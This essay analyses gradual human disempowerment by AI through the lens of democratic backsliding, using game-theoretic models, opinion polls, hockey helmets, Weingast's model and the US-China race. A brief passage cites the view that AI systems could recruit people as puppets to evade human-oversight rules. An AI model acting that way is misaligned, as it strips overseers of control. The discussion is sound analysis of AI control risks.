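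However, people have to notice a threat to their freedom before they can react to it. Jedlička also describes the opposite response, in which people grow attached to AI companions and come to prefer them to human company. He considers both responses plausible, so reactance is a reason people might resist, but it doesn't show that resistance will be more common than attachment.

His historical cases have a similar weakness. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rural labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. But the government sent soldiers against the Luddites and made frame-breaking a capital crime, and the textile industry kept mechanising. Jedlička grants that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. They are evidence against a smooth and unopposed decline, which is his main target, but correction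 also requires that resistance change the outcome.

The Luddites also had a large and immediate reason to object, because new machines threatened their living. A person who lets software handle her correspondence is saving time, and nothing in the Luddites' history suggests that she would resist. Their example is a better guide to how people may respond when AI takes their jobs.

Jedlička's more recent example is more encouraging. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, the union of American screenwriters, went on strike partly over AI and won contract rules on how studios may use it. Jedlička notes that the workers AI displaces are now often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. But the strike worked because the studios still needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of leverage. If they are right, resistance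 will work best early, while the losses are still small and fewer people have a reason to join.

Governments may later be better able to suppress revolt. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state could use AI-enhanced security forces to stop a revolution. Jedlička thinks they give too little attention to conflict, but he accepts that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also warns against survivorship bias. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but this doesn't guarantee that they will escape one involving AI that is smarter than they are.

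He has better grounds for doubting that the loss would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stronger labour protections and stricter AI laws than the United States, and China's government tightly controls how companies deploy AI. Countries that delegate to AI more slowly could keep human skills and institutions that others have lost, and the others could see what they had given up.

The part of Jedlička's forecast that most weakens the reassuring view is his prediction about how the public will divide. He imagines "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and businesses depend on AI, allied with the entrepreneurs who build it against "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or autonomy because of it. People were supposed to defend control because there was no alternative they detested, but this division would create one. An employee of an AI company might want strict human oversight but oppose a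 movement that demanded it because the movement also wanted to close her employer. In the example above, the platforms would move from 0.45 and 0.55 back towards 0.2 and 0.8, and the share of the scale where people put control first would fall from all of it to a third.

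## The view that the differences make correction less likely

Fear of a rival party gives voters a reason to excuse norm-breaking by their own party, but they can also vote for the rival to remove their party from office. People who are losing control over AI may have no such rival. On this view, that makes correction less likely: they may have less reason to excuse the loss of control, but they can't vote for an alternative.

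Backsliding is harmful, but it leaves voters several means of correcting it, provided the government still holds elections and counts the votes. Voters know when they can act. Another party is ready to govern, and its politicians can advance their careers by publicizing what the incumbent has done to the courts. The result binds everyone, including people who voted the other way or stayed at home, and the winners take over a state that they can use to undo the damage. Hungarians still had enough of these means in April 2026 to remove Orbán.

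Voters do not decide whether a bank should let a model approve its loans, and no rival team of loan officers is ready to take over. National politics does not obviously make up for this. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), a summary of an AP-NORC poll, reports that about eight in ten American adults think their government should prioritise keeping AI under human control. Few of them think either major party has an advantage in handling AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) likewise found that Americans want lawmakers to rein in AI but trust neither party to do it.

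The view that correction is less likely understates how many people are raising the alarm about AI. They include, as the Los Angeles Times notes, leaders of the companies that build the most advanced models. But they have no route to office if the public agrees with them. That could change, since data centres are already an issue in major midterm races.

### Voting and adopting

Even with many warnings, people who want to stop the loss of human control over AI could still add to it every day through the tools they choose, because choosing a tool is different from choosing a government.

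Take the voter first. Her side's victory is worth $b$ to her, its norm-breaking costs her $\delta M$, and her single vote decides the election with a small probability $p$. By voting for her side she gains, on average,

$$pb - p\,\delta M = p(b - \delta M)$$

This is positive whenever $b$ exceeds $\delta M$, however small $p$ is, so $p$ cancels. A voter with one chance in a million of deciding the election weighs the courts against her taxes in the same proportions as she would if the choice were hers alone. (In practice $p$ still matters a little. Finding out what the government did to the courts takes an evening whether or not her vote decides anything, so a small $p$ gives her less reason to bother.)

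Now suppose that a million people each decide whether to delegate a task to AI. The numbers here are an illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. Delegating brings each person a benefit $b = 1$, which she keeps. If everyone delegates, everyone also suffers a common loss $L = 20$, perhaps because no officials remain who could overrule the software. Each person's delegation adds only a share $p$ of that loss, here one in a million. She therefore delegates whenever

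$$b > pL$$

which is to say whenever 1 exceeds 0.00002. Everyone else faces the same choice, so everyone delegates, and each of them ends up with $1 - 20 = -19$.

Each person in this example cares about human control and can know all the numbers and foresee the outcome, yet delegating is still her best move. Valuing control more hardly helps. If $L$ were 20,000, her own share would be 0.02, and she would still delegate. On the reassuring view, even a weak attachment to human control should be enough when people have no rival to keep out, but in this example even a very strong attachment is not enough.

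Some losses fall on the person who delegates. If she lets software choose her investments, she loses the ability to manage them herself, so the fuller condition for delegating is $b > \delta M + pL$. This suggests that people will be more careful with their own money than with a shared institution.

Group size matters a great deal. In a group of ten, $p$ is 0.1 and each person's own share of the loss is 2, so she keeps the task without being told to. With these numbers, she would stop doing so in groups larger than twenty. This is one reason Davidson's hopes rest on a small number of leaders rather than on the public, which will always be a large group.

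The example also assumes that people are selfish, which is its weakest assumption. One person's delegation causes everyone else a total loss of about 20. Someone who cares about a stranger's loss even a tenth as much as her own would count that as 2, and would hold back. People do sometimes act this way, but she has to believe that her delegation does harm even though the harm is spread so thinly that no one would notice it.

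### Adopting one way and voting the other

The economist Thomas Schelling found the same pattern among ice hockey players. In 1969, Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from an opponent's stick. Players still went without helmets because they were vain, feared ridicule, or thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player told *Newsweek* that this was foolish, but said, "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them". Green's teammate Don Awrey announced that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anyone said, but Schelling (1973) remarks in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* that Boston's television viewers knew he did not wear one. A column in the Taipei Times (2005) adds that players who vote by secret ballot almost always favour a rule requiring helmets.

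Schelling calls such cases many-person prisoner's dilemmas. One choice is best for each person whatever the others do, but everyone is better off when more of the others refrain from it. A large enough group can also gain by refraining together, even if nobody else does. In the AI illustration, the smallest such group is just over 5% of the population ($b/L$). If 100,000 of the million people keep their tasks, the common loss falls from 20 to 18, so each of them ends up with −18 instead of −19. The other 900,000 get −17 because they also have the convenience. Any member of the group could gain almost 1 by leaving it, so a voluntary agreement is likely to break down.

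A binding vote removes that temptation. If the choice is between everyone delegating and no one delegating, a vote for delegation is worth $p(b - L)$, or $-19p$. The $p$ cancels, as it did for the voter, and she votes against delegation. The same person can therefore delegate on Monday and vote to restrict delegation on Tuesday without contradicting herself, because the first decision covers one task and the second covers a million.

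Opinion polls show a similar pattern. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans want more regulation of AI, up six points since December 2025, while 12% want less. Even the heaviest users of AI overwhelmingly want more. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in which 42% called AI good for society and 50% called it good for them personally. The gap is in the direction the illustration suggests, but it is only eight points, and 49% said that AI was bad for them personally.

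These answers don't prove that the illustration is right. A heavy user who wants more regulation may be thinking of jobs or hacking rather than human control, though 62% in the Ipsos poll did see a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. People can also agree with a pollster without giving anything up, as the Venezuelans who praised democracy did. The illustration does show that heavy use of AI is poor evidence that people accept losing control over it. Critics who call such users hypocrites are treating the choice to use AI as if it were an opinion on how AI should be controlled.

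The benefit of delegating may also depend on how many others do it. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models people who can either check what an AI system produces or pass it on unchecked. Each person does best by passing it on, but if everyone does, nobody can trust what anyone else has written. As more people stop checking, those who still check fall behind. Hila calls this "delegation lock-in" because even people who would have preferred to check end up delegating. $b$ therefore grows as more people delegate, because delegating now also keeps a person from falling behind.

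Hila does not think lock-in is inevitable. A stubborn minority may keep checking, colleagues who discuss the matter openly may feel bound by what they agree, and institutions can change the payoffs with disclosure rules, audits and penalties. Lock-in may also break down on its own if undetected errors pile up. The model is purely theoretical, so we cannot use it to determine which outcome is most likely.

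### Why the tools of correction may weaken too

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would "not necessarily" notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, because the pressures on the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. If people try to protect their jobs through legislation and public opinion, companies that profit from replacing them with AI can spend some of that profit on lobbying and persuasion, obtain weaker rules, and then replace more people. The tobacco industry spent money for decades to influence policy and attitudes to smoking, even though it needed human workers and customers.

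Using one system to correct another can also just move the problem from one to the other. If AI takes over most paid work, a government could tax the profits and pay everyone an income. But a government funded by taxes on AI would not need its citizens to be productive and cooperative, as one funded by their taxes does, and it would also control their income. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states with large oil revenues, which can depend less on their citizens. Mowshowitz agrees with nearly all of their argument but doubts that taxes matter this much. He thinks ordinary people's influence comes mainly from what they could do if the government ignored them, such as strike, rebel or stop working, and he expects AI to take away their ability to do these things as well.

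Elections would continue, but politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them, and what existing law says. A board set up to review an AI system's decisions might need a second AI system to understand them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an end state in which people keep the vote and all their formal authority but can no longer contest decisions, because each decision made without them has reduced the expertise they need to judge the next.

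Incumbents, too, weaken the institutions that could correct them, as Orbán did with Hungary's parliament. But he still needed people to staff his ministries, pay taxes and count the votes, and many of those people could vote against him. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to end governments' need for people in such roles.

If the links between the economy, culture and the state are indifferent to human values, as Kulveit and colleagues describe them, the same links can also help correct the harm. A government that still answers to voters can regulate companies, and a hostile public can stop buying from them. The paper's argument is a good reason not to rely on checks and balances, but it doesn't establish that the harmful influence will outweigh the correction. The links also reinforce harm strongly only once AI has displaced many people, so correction should be easier early on. Kulveit and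 colleagues believe that people can still intervene.

### Laws as the missing collective choice

A legislature can make the binding choice that individuals can't make alone. In the illustration, a fine of 1 for delegating would lead everyone to keep the task, so no one would pay it. Societies handle many such problems with rules like the one hockey players were asking for.

The fine has to rise with the benefit, though. If better software raises $b$ from 1 to 5, a fine of 1 won't deter anyone. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that the more value a rule requiring human oversight sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. They expect such rules to serve mostly as stopgaps. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could enforce them, partly because AI systems could recruit people as puppets, and he expects many people would agree to do this. He also thinks an overseer who argues with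 the AI or slows it down is likely to be replaced.

Voters also have to want the fine. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2018) tested this in *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects*, where students played a two-person prisoner's dilemma and then voted on whether to tax it. Suppose that a player who helps loses 1 and gives the other player 3. (These numbers are invented, but they have the same structure as the experiment.) Without a tax, neither player helps and both get 0. With a tax of 0.5 on helping and 2 on refusing, helping is the better move whatever the other player does, so both help and each gets $3 - 1 - 0.5 = 1.5$. But a voter who expects everyone to go on refusing thinks the tax would just take 2 from each player.

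Most students voted against the tax, although students earned more in the taxed game. They underestimated how much it would change other people's behaviour. When Dal Bó and colleagues randomly shifted those expectations, students who expected the tax to produce more cooperation were less likely to vote against it. Most of those who began in the taxed game voted to abolish the tax. This is worrying for any human-oversight rule already in force, since repealing it would save money immediately. Support for the untaxed game fell as students voted repeatedly and came to know both games, but voters may not get many chances to learn this way with AI.

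Ordinary politics also brings back the problem that Svolik described. In a referendum on human control alone, a voter would give up only convenience by supporting it. In a general election, she can support it only by voting for a party's whole platform, and she may detest that party. According to Navigator Research, Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to prioritise AI, though it ranks below issues like inflation. Relying on a law to protect human control therefore puts people back in the position of voters, with the same reasons to tolerate things they dislike.

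A country's laws don't bind other countries. In Schelling's whaling example, ships that respect a quota gain nothing if enough others hunt without limit. Countries that restrict AI could be in the same position, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies might then be those whose people have the least control.

In a comment on GideonF (2025), *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, David Manheim pointed out that even within one country, a large majority cannot quickly stop a particular system. If most citizens of a liberal democracy wanted a company to switch off a data centre and stop running a certain model, they still couldn't be sure of getting their way, because the law protects the company and the process takes time. Manheim thought this gave critics of gradual disempowerment a reasonable argument, since people can't lose a power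 they never had, and companies were ignoring laws long before AI. Krueger replied that AI had already begun to make a difference, and that other technologies for turning money into influence had done so earlier.

Manheim is right about speed, but a majority that cares enough can usually get a law passed eventually, because legislators want to keep their seats. The protections that slow it down are worth having, because a future leader like Viktor Orbán could abuse the power to switch off any company's computers overnight.

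Delay is more dangerous if stopping gets harder every year. GideonF, summarising an early draft of a paper, assumes that people know how to build AI systems that shut down when told to. He still describes ways they could become unable to use the off switch. Daily life could depend so heavily on automated organisations that shutting them down would be a catastrophe. Companies that used the switch could lose out to those that never did. Each owner would also prefer the others to shut down their systems first, so that it could outcompete them before shutting down its own. GideonF treats this as a dilemma that the owners face only once, whereas Davidson expects a few leaders to face it repeatedly and learn to cooperate.

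## Whether there is an opposing side to fear

Voters may fear the opposing side because they dislike its policies, dislike its supporters, or expect it to break democratic rules as soon as it can. Graham and Svolik's explanation depends only on the dislike of policies. The subversion dilemma depends on the expectation of rule-breaking, which would be harder to reproduce with AI. Many people already dislike AI companies, but that gives them no reason to excuse a loss of control. To excuse it, they would have to believe that some rival would gain if their own side held back.

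### Expecting the other side to cheat

*Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding* (Braley, Lenz, Adjodah and colleagues, 2023) provides the main evidence for the subversion dilemma. The idea comes from international relations, where a state that fears an attack may strike first even though it would rather have peace. In the paper's survey of 1,973 people, American partisans were more willing to subvert democratic norms the more they believed the other party's supporters were willing to do so. Braley and colleagues report in a post about the study that this held even after they accounted for how strongly people identified with their party, how extreme their policy views were, and how much they disliked the other party. Democrats and Republicans both greatly overestimated the other side's willingness, by almost the same amount.

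A survey like this can't establish which came first. Someone who wants to close polling stations in the other party's towns has a motive to believe the other party would do the same to hers. Braley and colleagues therefore ran two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 participants, to try to change the belief directly. They asked partisans seven questions about the other side's commitment to democracy and, after each answer, told them what the other side's supporters had really said. Compared with people who got no feedback, these partisans became more committed to democratic norms and less willing to vote for candidates who break them. The post adds that the same treatment ranked first of 25 at lowering anti-democratic attitudes in a later Stanford study of 32,059 people.

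The post compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, but the results fit a slightly different game better. Suppose that two parties can each keep the rules or break them (the numbers are invented). If both keep them, a voter gets 3. If both break them, she gets 1. If only her party breaks them, she gets 2, because she has power but a damaged democracy, and if only the other party does, she gets 0. Let $q$ be the probability, in her mind, that the other party will break the rules. On average she gets

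$$3(1-q) \text{ from keeping the rules, and } 2(1-q) + q = 2 - q \text{ from breaking them}$$

Keeping the rules is better when $q$ is below one half. A voter who puts $q$ at 0.6 expects 1.2 from keeping the rules and 1.4 from breaking them, so she wants her party to break them. If someone convinces her that $q$ is really 0.3, the figures become 2.1 and 1.7, and she wants her party to keep the rules, though she values democracy no more than before. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side would keep the rules if it were sure the other would too.

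Reassurance stops working if being the only one to break the rules is worth 4 instead of 2. She then gets $4 - 3q$ from breaking them and $3 - 3q$ from keeping them, so breaking them is better by exactly 1 whatever $q$ is. This is a true prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round she would learn from good news about her opponents only that they are easy to exploit. Good news did change people's answers, so many of Braley's participants were probably playing something closer to the assurance game.

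Partisans' fears about the other side's voters seem exaggerated. *Uncommon and nonpartisan* found that majorities of both Democrats and Republicans opposed every violation of democratic norms in its survey, and the parties differed by at most about five points on each. But a voter also has to worry about the other party's politicians, who may break rules that their supporters would rather keep. *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy* suggests that partisans may judge the other side by what they see it do. A Democrat who watched Republicans storm the Capitol has good reason to suspect that some Republican voters accept such behaviour, and the average Republican's survey answers don't remove that risk.

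### Disliking the other side

Dislike seems to matter less than this expectation, at least in the United States. *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?* (Broockman, Kalla and Westwood, 2023) used a money game to change how Americans felt about the other party. One player receives money and can send part of it to a second player. The amount sent is tripled, and the second player decides how much to send back. Participants always played second. Over three rounds, they were paired with supporters of the other party who either sent them a large share of the money or sent nothing, apparently because of the participant's party.

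People who met trusting opponents felt much warmer towards the other party and minded less about having its supporters around them. Their support for democratic norms, their loyalty to their own party's legislators and their reactions to those legislators' votes did not change. In a fifth survey, Broockman and colleagues replaced the game with an exercise about a friend from the other party and corrections of false beliefs about who that party's supporters are and what policies they want. They again found no effect on support for norms.

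This is compatible with Braley's results, because a person can like her neighbour and still expect his party to rig the next election. None of Broockman's treatments told people whether the other side would keep to democratic rules. Dislike may also have slower effects, and Broockman and colleagues measured only immediate ones. Their treatments were better at reducing hostility than at increasing it.

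Results from other countries differ. University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes an experiment in nine democracies, in which researchers told a third of the participants that supporters of opposing parties have a lot in common and asked them to write down three similarities. The exercise reduced hostility, made people less willing to discriminate against opponents, and raised support for democratic principles, but it had no such effect in the United States. Lars Erik Berntzen, one of the researchers, suggests that American hostility may be too high for an experiment to reduce. That can't fully explain the American result, because Broockman's game did reduce hostility and support for norms still didn't change.

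### Weaker results elsewhere

If the subversion dilemma is a general feature of politics, it should also appear in countries with several parties. Bordeleau (2025), in *Citizen Support for Democracy and Undemocratic Practices*, looked for it among 3,033 people in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. Respondents rated each party's commitment to democracy from 0 to 10, then rated their own agreement with twelve undemocratic statements from 1 to 5.

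They did rate their own party as more democratic than its rivals. According to the theory, people who give the other parties low ratings should be more willing to accept undemocratic practices. Bordeleau found this in the United Kingdom, but the effect was tiny. Rating the other parties 10 instead of 0 predicted about 0.27 points less support for undemocratic practices. In Australia, it predicted about 0.27 points more support, and in Canada he found no clear link. A fifty-year age difference predicted a change roughly twice as large, with younger people more tolerant of undemocratic practices.

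Some of this may come from what he measured, since many of his statements don't mention opponents, such as the one that governments should be able to bend the law to solve pressing issues. Someone could agree with that because of a flood or a housing shortage rather than fear of another party. In the United Kingdom, the link appeared for reversing election results, using force to block policies, making it harder for some people to vote, and closing biased media organisations, all of which a frightened partisan could use against the other side. Bordeleau suggests that the dilemma may arise only where there are two dominant parties, or where opponents are already breaking the rules.

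The American result is also disputed. Bordeleau cites a 2023 article by James Druckman, according to whose title correcting misperceptions "does not robustly reduce support for undemocratic practices or partisan violence". Druckman measured support with almost the same seven actions as Braley, including ignoring rulings by the other party's judges and reducing polling stations in that party's towns. The large Stanford study supports Braley's finding, but the size of the effect is still uncertain.

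Politicians often try to increase this fear. Bor and Mazepus (2026), in *Subverting democracy in the name of democracy*, tested whether doing so helps them. Just before the 2024 presidential election, 3,008 Americans read a short news story about a state law that let an official intervene in vote counts and order new elections. Bor and Mazepus varied which party had passed the law and what reason that party gave. In one version, the party said the law would stop the other party from committing election fraud.

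On a scale from 0 to 1, support was 0.10 higher when the respondent's own party had passed the law. Blaming the other party added only 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero, but only 59% of respondents could identify the reason afterwards. Bor and Mazepus then ran a similar experiment with 2,000 Poles, about a government taking over public television, and made inattentive respondents read the story again. This time, blaming the other party added 0.04, while support was 0.20 higher when the respondent's own party was responsible.

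People who already expect the worst of their opponents may have little room to become more afraid, so this doesn't refute Braley. But it suggests that favouritism towards one's own party is a more robust cause of tolerance than any particular belief about the opposing side. The absence of an opposing side therefore matters less to the comparison with AI than it first appeared to, because people with no rival to fear might still make excuses for whoever they regard as their own.

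### Parties as rivals over AI

Voters would excuse a loss of human control over AI for partisan reasons only if they associated keeping control with a party they fear. American polls suggest that they mostly don't. In February, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In a YouGov (2026) poll at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said "too quickly".

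The AP-NORC poll found a wider gap between the parties. About three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, according to the Los Angeles Times. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down, so his supporters may be following him, though two polls with different wording can't establish that. Most people in both parties still agreed that the government should keep AI under human control.

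Distrust of both parties on AI extends to their own supporters. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of each party's supporters said their party was better equipped to handle AI. The Washington Times (2026) reports similar distrust in a March NBC News poll, in which 57% of voters thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

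Party loyalty plays some part. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a January poll in which only a few groups had a majority confident in the government's ability to regulate AI. They included supporters of Trump's MAGA movement (57%) and Republican men (55%). These people may trust the government because their own side runs it. If so, they could excuse its weak oversight but object to weak oversight by a government run by the other party, as partisans do with norm-breaking.

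Hostile camps can also form without parties. *Affective polarization and democratic erosion* notes that they have formed over Brexit and Catalan independence, and it studies Chile's 2022 vote on a new constitution, when few Chileans identified with any party. The pro-AI and anti-AI blocs that Jedlička predicts could form this way too, but they would need a question that splits the public. So far the main questions about control don't, so there is hardly an opposing camp to fear. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that 72% of adults surveyed had used a major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on matters like hiring, loans and parole.

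Americans do seem to distrust AI companies. In May, CBS News (2026) found that 78% of adults thought AI companies and developers were trying to encourage AI's use to give themselves more power. Unlike fear of a rival party, which can lead people to tolerate norm-breaking, this distrust gives them one more reason to defend human control over AI, since doing so would hurt the companies.

### China

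China is a better candidate for the opposing side. Trump argues that slowing AI development would give China an advantage, much as a partisan argues for breaking a norm before the other side does. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". His predecessor, Joe Biden, wanted to keep the technology from adversaries such as China, which might use it for cyberattacks or to strengthen their armed forces.

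The public shares some of this concern. In Pew's June survey of 3,488 adults, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too or not at all important. The share calling it extremely or very important was higher among Republicans (54%) than Democrats (34%), and higher among people aged 65 and over (56%) than those under 30 (26%).

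Caring about the race, however, is different from accepting less control in order to win it. In December 2025, Fox News found that eight in ten voters preferred careful development, to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development, to stay ahead of countries like China. Caution was an easy answer because the question didn't include the possibility that being careful might mean losing. Napolitan News Service (2026) included it in March, when it asked voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might allow a country like China to become the world leader. 43% chose limited regulation, 33% chose strict rules, and 23% were unsure.

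When voters were shown the downside of caution, a third put the rivalry with China first, a substantial minority. Republicans were no less worried than Democrats about weak regulation, which 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats called the bigger risk. If fear of China affected voters the way fear of a rival party does, we would expect Republicans to be more tolerant of weak regulation, because they care more about American leadership.

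Many people want both to be careful with AI and to stay ahead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. A country with a long lead can do both for a while. But in Pew's survey, 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought the United States was, while the rest called it even or were unsure. Anyone who believes China is already ahead can't expect to get both unless China slows down too.

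If forced to choose, these people would decide based on which of the two games they think they are in. Some may want to slow down as long as China does the same, and an agreement that both countries can verify would give them enough assurance. Others may want the lead whatever China does. They would see a Chinese slowdown as a chance to pull further ahead, and would look for ways around an agreement. The two groups call for very different policies, but the polls don't separate them.

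Reassuring Americans about AI is harder than it was for Braley to reassure Democrats. Democrats feared what ordinary Republicans intended, so she could tell them what Republicans had said in a survey. American fears about AI concern what the Chinese government and Chinese companies are building, which a survey can't reveal. Davidson's point about inspecting another country's training data and code also applies.

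Going first also achieves different things in the two cases. If a party breaks the rules to keep its rival out of power and succeeds, its supporters are safe from what they feared. Suppose instead that the United States lets AI systems plan military operations with little human review because it expects China to do so. It may stay ahead of China, but American officers will have lost some of their ability to direct or check those operations, and staying ahead does not restore it. If both countries do this, people in both have less control than before.

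An official could answer that losing to China would leave Americans with even less control over their future, so a partial loss of control is better. That may sometimes be true, but it has to be argued case by case, because the danger from a rival's AI doesn't by itself make one's own AI easier to control. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher whom the Associated Press interviewed for its report on the AP-NORC poll, couldn't see why the country had to settle for "Well, they're doing it, so we have to do it".

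### Competing companies

AI companies have the clearest rivals. Some of their leaders want a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, according to the Los Angeles Times, but the companies keep building more advanced AI. This could be hypocrisy, but it also fits an assurance game, in which each might gladly slow down with the others but refuse to do it alone.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning resembles the partisan's. On this account, safety still matters to the company, but pausing would give a rival the advantage. Whether it pauses now depends on its rivals as well as on the danger.

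Suppose every company adopted this rule and a pause took three months. A company six months ahead of the next could pause and still be in front when it resumed. A company only one month ahead would end the pause two months behind, so it would keep going, and so would everyone behind it. At most one company at a time can have a significant lead over all the others, so the rule would exempt nearly all of them from pausing nearly all the time. In a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is probably greatest, it would exempt them all. None would have broken its own policy, even though all of them might prefer that everyone paused.

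A rule like this could also be convenient for companies. Pausing is expensive, so a company that doesn't want to pause has a reason to describe its competitors as close behind and careless. Braley and colleagues make a similar point about politicians, who may start democratic backsliding by accusing their opponents of planning it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company fears its rivals or is using them as an excuse, because it would go on developing AI in either case.

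In these cases, it is mostly executives and officials who are afraid, which is the largest departure from the subversion dilemma as Braley describes it. In an election, the frightened voter also decides. When a bank automates its loan decisions, its directors worry about other banks and choose to automate, while its customers do neither.

Fear of a rival could therefore lead to a loss of human control over AI even if most of the public doesn't share it. An executive who has convinced her board that a competitor is about to overtake them doesn't also need to convince her customers. The analogy with voters roughly fits companies and governments, which have rivals and may well act first because they expect those rivals to. It is much weaker as a prediction of what ordinary people would accept. Bor and Mazepus's experiments suggest that just telling people about a threat from the other side wins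 over few of them, although a foreign government may be more frightening than a domestic party.

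## Whether anyone can be blamed

Voters who excuse norm-breaking know whose norm-breaking they are excusing, because people in office cause most backsliding. Svolik classified the 197 cases between 1973 and 2018 in which Freedom House downgraded a country from Free or Partly Free. The largest group, 88 cases, were executive takeovers, his term for an elected incumbent subverting democracy. Another 46 were military coups. Before the 1990s, takeovers were only slightly more common than coups, but since the 2000s they have made up four out of every five democratic breakdowns.

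Some of this follows from how Svolik sorted the cases. A takeover is by definition something an incumbent does, so all 88 takeovers had a culprit. In another 35 downgrades, the authority of the state decayed through political instability (21 cases) or escalating civil conflict (14). Svolik doesn't count these as democratic breakdowns, and his explanation of why voters put up with incumbents was never meant to cover them. (In 15 more, the executive was unelected to begin with. His categories add up to 184, not 197.) If institutions gradually stop answering to people because of AI, without anyone having planned it, the result may have more in common with those 35 cases than with the 88 takeovers.

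The political scientist Larry Bartels assigns even more responsibility to leaders in *Democracy Erodes from the Top* (2023), a study of public opinion in Europe. He argues that European attitudes changed little while commentators were describing a populist wave. Hungarians who elected Orbán in 2010 were largely voting out a discredited Socialist government, and Poles who elected Law and Justice in 2015 were choosing what looked like a fairly conventional conservative party. Neither electorate had asked for what its leaders then did to the courts and the media.

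Bartels and Svolik are compatible, since voters can re-elect politicians who broke norms even if they never asked them to. But if Bartels is right, public tolerance explains less about how backsliding starts than the analogy with AI assumes. For AI, the equivalent questions would be what a few executives and officials decide to do and whether anyone can remove them.

### Why a culprit helps people resist

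Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) contains a simple model of how rulers get away with abuses. A ruler faces two groups of citizens, A and B, and falls only if both resist him. He can violate the rights of both groups or of just one.

The following numbers are invented, but the structure is Weingast's. Each group has 8 while the ruler respects its rights. A violation takes 3 from the victim, and a group that resists loses 1 whether or not the resistance works. If both groups resist, the ruler loses power and his victims get back what he took. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second.

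| | Ruler wrongs only B | Ruler wrongs both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither resists | 8, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Only A resists | 7, 5 | 4, 5 |
| Only B resists | 8, 4 | 5, 4 |
| Both resist | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |

Suppose the ruler wrongs only B. Whatever B does, A gets 8 by staying out and 7 by resisting, so A stays out. B can't win alone, so it gives in and gets 5 rather than the 4 it would get by resisting. The ruler can make A's choice even easier by giving A part of what he took from B. Svolik's partisans are in roughly A's position when their government turns the courts against the other side.

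A has a reason to help B if the ruler will commit further wrongs. Suppose the ruler will wrong A next unless someone stops him now, and B will help A then only if A helps B now. By helping, A loses 1 today but avoids a loss of 3 later. Helping is worthwhile as long as A gives a later loss more than a third of the weight it gives an equal loss today.

If the ruler wrongs both groups at once, they have a coordination problem. Let $q$ be the probability, in A's mind, that B will resist. By resisting, A expects

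$$7q + 4(1-q) = 4 + 3q$$

and by giving in it gets 5, so A resists only if $q$ is above one third. Both groups want the ruler gone, and both may still sit at home because each doubts the other.

Weingast's remedy is a clear line that citizens agree on in advance. If a constitution allows a president two terms and he seeks a third, neither group has to guess whether the other has noticed or objects, so $q$ can be high. Incumbents know this, which is probably one reason they prefer measures that are legal and debatable. Backsliding is therefore already a hard case for this remedy, even though everyone can name the culprit.

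### Drawing a line for thousands of offices

Now suppose that 5,000 public offices handling matters such as benefits, licences and parole each let software decide a few more cases every year. Group A thinks this has gone too far once software decides 30% of cases on its own, while Group B's limit is 60%. When the figure reaches 40%, A sees a violation and B doesn't, so A waits, because it would be resisting alone for a payoff of 4.

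By the time B agrees, resisting may be harder, because the offices have let experienced staff go. If resisting now lowers A's payoff by 2 instead of 1, A expects $6q + 3(1-q)$ from resisting and needs $q$ to be above two thirds. If it lowers the payoff by 3, A gains nothing by resisting, even if B is certain to join in. The two groups always agreed that control matters, but their disagreement about where the violation began delayed them until resisting was no longer worthwhile.

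A legislature could draw the line for them by requiring, for instance, that a named official read the file before any agency refuses a benefit. People could then see the same breach at the same moment, as they can with a third term. But the rule would apply to each office separately, while the loss people face is the total across all offices. If the 5,000 offices are of equal size, each contributes 0.02% of the national total, so the head of any one office can truthfully say that stopping would make almost no difference. An office can also comply with the rule while its officials approve whatever the software recommends.

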